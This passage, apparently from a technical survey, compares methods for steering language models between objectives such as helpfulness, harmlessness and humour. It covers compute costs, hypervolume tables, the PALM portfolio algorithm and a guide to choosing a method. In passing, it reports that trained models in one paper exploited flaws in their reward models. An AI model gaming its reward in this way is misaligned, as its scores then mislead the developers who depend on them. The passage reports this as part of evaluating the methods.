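The large ratios in both studies mostly reflect the number of training runs, so they depend on how many settings the developer wants. Training one specialist took 9.27 GPU-hours, about as long as training MAESTRO, and each specialist in the second study generated as many completions as LambdaMix. Three specialists would take about 28 GPU-hours, or three times as long as MAESTRO.

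The GPU-hours don't include building reward models, searching for settings or serving users. The completion counts leave out elapsed time, response length and extra work per update, such as LambdaMix's second adapter. Equal budgets also don't guarantee that models are equally far along in training, since prompting can take much longer than CLP to learn to follow the weights.

Neither count includes the work needed to change the objectives. Developers can add humour to a Rewarded Soups system by training one more expert, and if suitable experts already exist, merging them takes almost no compute. With LambdaMix, they would have to train the adapters together again.

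Methods that mix predictions use more compute each time they generate text. In *MATO*'s tests, a single trained model took 0.05 seconds per token, MOD took 0.12, and MATO took 0.16, or 0.12 to 0.15 with its prompts processed in parallel. Rewards-in-Context needed 3.4 hours of training. If all these times are for the same hardware, MATO's extra 0.11 seconds per token adds up to 3.4 hours after about 111,000 tokens, or 370 answers of 300 tokens each. Avoiding training saves compute only when few people use the system or the preferences change often.

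### Where the alternatives do better

HoE was the strongest alternative to LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B. The table compares hypervolumes reported by Karouzos and Aletras. Linear merging is their version of Rewarded Soups, and all the methods standardise each reward separately.

| Base model | Task | LambdaMix | HoE | Linear merging | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.463 |
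| | Maths with instructions | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.414 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| | Maths with instructions | 0.810 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.855 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| | Maths with instructions | 0.890 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.830 |

HoE also gave users good control on Olmo, with one reversal across helpfulness and harmlessness and none on maths. On Qwen3.5-9B, it had eight reversals on helpfulness and harmlessness, and only two of its eleven settings were non-dominated.

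Olmo may differ because the version tested, which appears to be a pretrained model without chat tuning, had more to gain from training, and because HoE generated three times as many completions as LambdaMix.

In the first Olmo result, linear merging at weights of 0 and 1 should reproduce two of the five specialists exactly. But the merged models' helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 across the settings, while the specialists' varied by only 0.53. The experts used for merging, and probably for HoE, therefore seem to differ from the specialists in the table. On maths, the merged models and specialists have nearly equal accuracy ranges (0.283 and 0.290), so HoE's lead there is easier to trust.

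In *MATO*'s tests of helpfulness and humour with Qwen3-8B, specialists, MOD and Rewards-in-Context all gave smooth trade-offs but generally scored lower than the training-free methods, including ordinary prompting. The paper's own method, also called MATO, scored well and had better-spread trade-offs than the other training-free methods.

The trained models' low scores are surprising because the same reward models were used to train and score them. The paper suggests a mismatch between training and test data as an explanation, although both came from HH-RLHF. It also finds that the trained models exploited flaws in the reward models, but this should have raised their scores. Weak training runs could also explain the result, and the comparison doesn't include MAESTRO or LambdaMix. Still, it shows that developers should compare any trained model with the original model using the best prompt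 they can write.

That prompt can be hard to improve on when people state preferences in words. In another test in the same paper, each request came with four written preferences, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer satisfied all of them. Qwen3-8B succeeded 43% of the time without the preferences, 70% with them in the prompt and 75% with MATO. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 21%, 31% and 39%.

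### A small portfolio of models

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, ask how few models are enough to serve every preference nearly as well as a specialist would. Their algorithm, PALM, has three stages:

1. Build a grid of preference vectors, with finer spacing where a small change in a weight is a large change in proportion.
2. Train a model only at grid points where the existing models might be inadequate.
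3. Remove models that the others make unnecessary.

The second stage needs an upper bound on the reward a specialist could reach if it were trained. The best achievable weighted reward is a convex function of the weights $w$, so between two values of $w$ that already have trained specialists, it can't rise above the straight line joining the best achievable rewards at those two values.

For example, suppose the specialist for (1, 0) scores (1, 0.4) and the one for (0, 1) scores (0.4, 1), with no KL penalty. At equal weights, each has a weighted score of 0.7, but the line puts the upper limit at 1, so PALM trains a third model there. If that model scores (0.8, 0.8), the upper limit at $w = (2/3, 1/3)$ falls to 0.867, and the best existing models score 0.8. The gap is largest there and at (1/3, 2/3), so the three models are within 8% of the best possible score for every preference, and PALM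 can stop.

In general, PALM guarantees that for every $w$, at least one model in the portfolio earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the best value, minus $\delta$. The value here is the weighted reward after the KL penalty. The number of models for $M$ objectives is at most

$$M\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{a}\right)^{M-1}$$

where $\mu$ and $a$ set the fineness of the grid. The proportional loss $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\mu$, and $\delta$ shrinks as $\mu$ and $a$ do. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $a = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,100 models for two objectives and 680 million for four. The largest portfolios in the experiments were far smaller:

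| Task | Objectives | How the models were made | Grid points | Models made | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, brevity and helpfulness | 2 | Full fine-tuning | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | MOD | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | MOD | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4, chosen from 19 | Adapters | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

PALM's portfolios usually had smaller worst-case losses than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random preferences. Even spacing can produce a nearly redundant model. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model at (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as the one at (0, 1). PALM instead chose about (0.70, 0.30), and that model's answer differed from those at both extremes. On HelpSteer, the portfolios built for four objectives did only moderately worse when Kim and colleagues tested them on preferences over all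 19.

The guarantee compares the portfolio only with what the same training method can achieve, so a portfolio built with a weak method can meet it and still perform poorly. The proportional loss can also be misleading because the zero point of reward-model scores is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would make almost any single model look near-optimal. PALM reduces storage and testing more than training, since it involved making 11 or 12 HelpSteer models to keep five.

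Portfolios can be combined with a trained conditioned model, though Kim and colleagues don't compare the two. A conditioned model can supply a policy for any $w$ without further training, so PALM could use it to find a few distinct presets. Developers could then test each preset thoroughly before release, which they can't do for every position of a slider.

### Which to choose

The table suggests a first choice for each situation. "Exact control" means that small changes in a numeric weight should have predictable effects. Evidence on more than three objectives is limited, so developers with many objectives should first look for ones that rise and fall together and drop those that are redundant.

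| Objectives | Users | Control needed | Access to the model | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, stated in words | Any number | Rough | Text only | Prompting |
| Several, changing often | Few | Moderate | Token probabilities | MATO |
| Two or three | A few groups with known, fixed preferences | Exact at those settings | Full, with training | Specialists |
| Two to five | Many who are happy with presets | A few distinct choices | Full, with training | A portfolio |
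| Two | Many with their own weights | Exact | Full, with training | Jointly trained adapters, as in LambdaMix |
| Two or three | Many with their own weights, sharing one set of parameters | Moderate | Full, with training | A trained prompt-conditioned model, as in MAESTRO |
| A growing list, with an expert for each | Many | Moderate | Parameters of matching experts | Rewarded Soups, then HoE if merging is too weak |
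| A few, with experts of different designs | Few | Moderate | Token probabilities from every expert, with a shared vocabulary | MOD |
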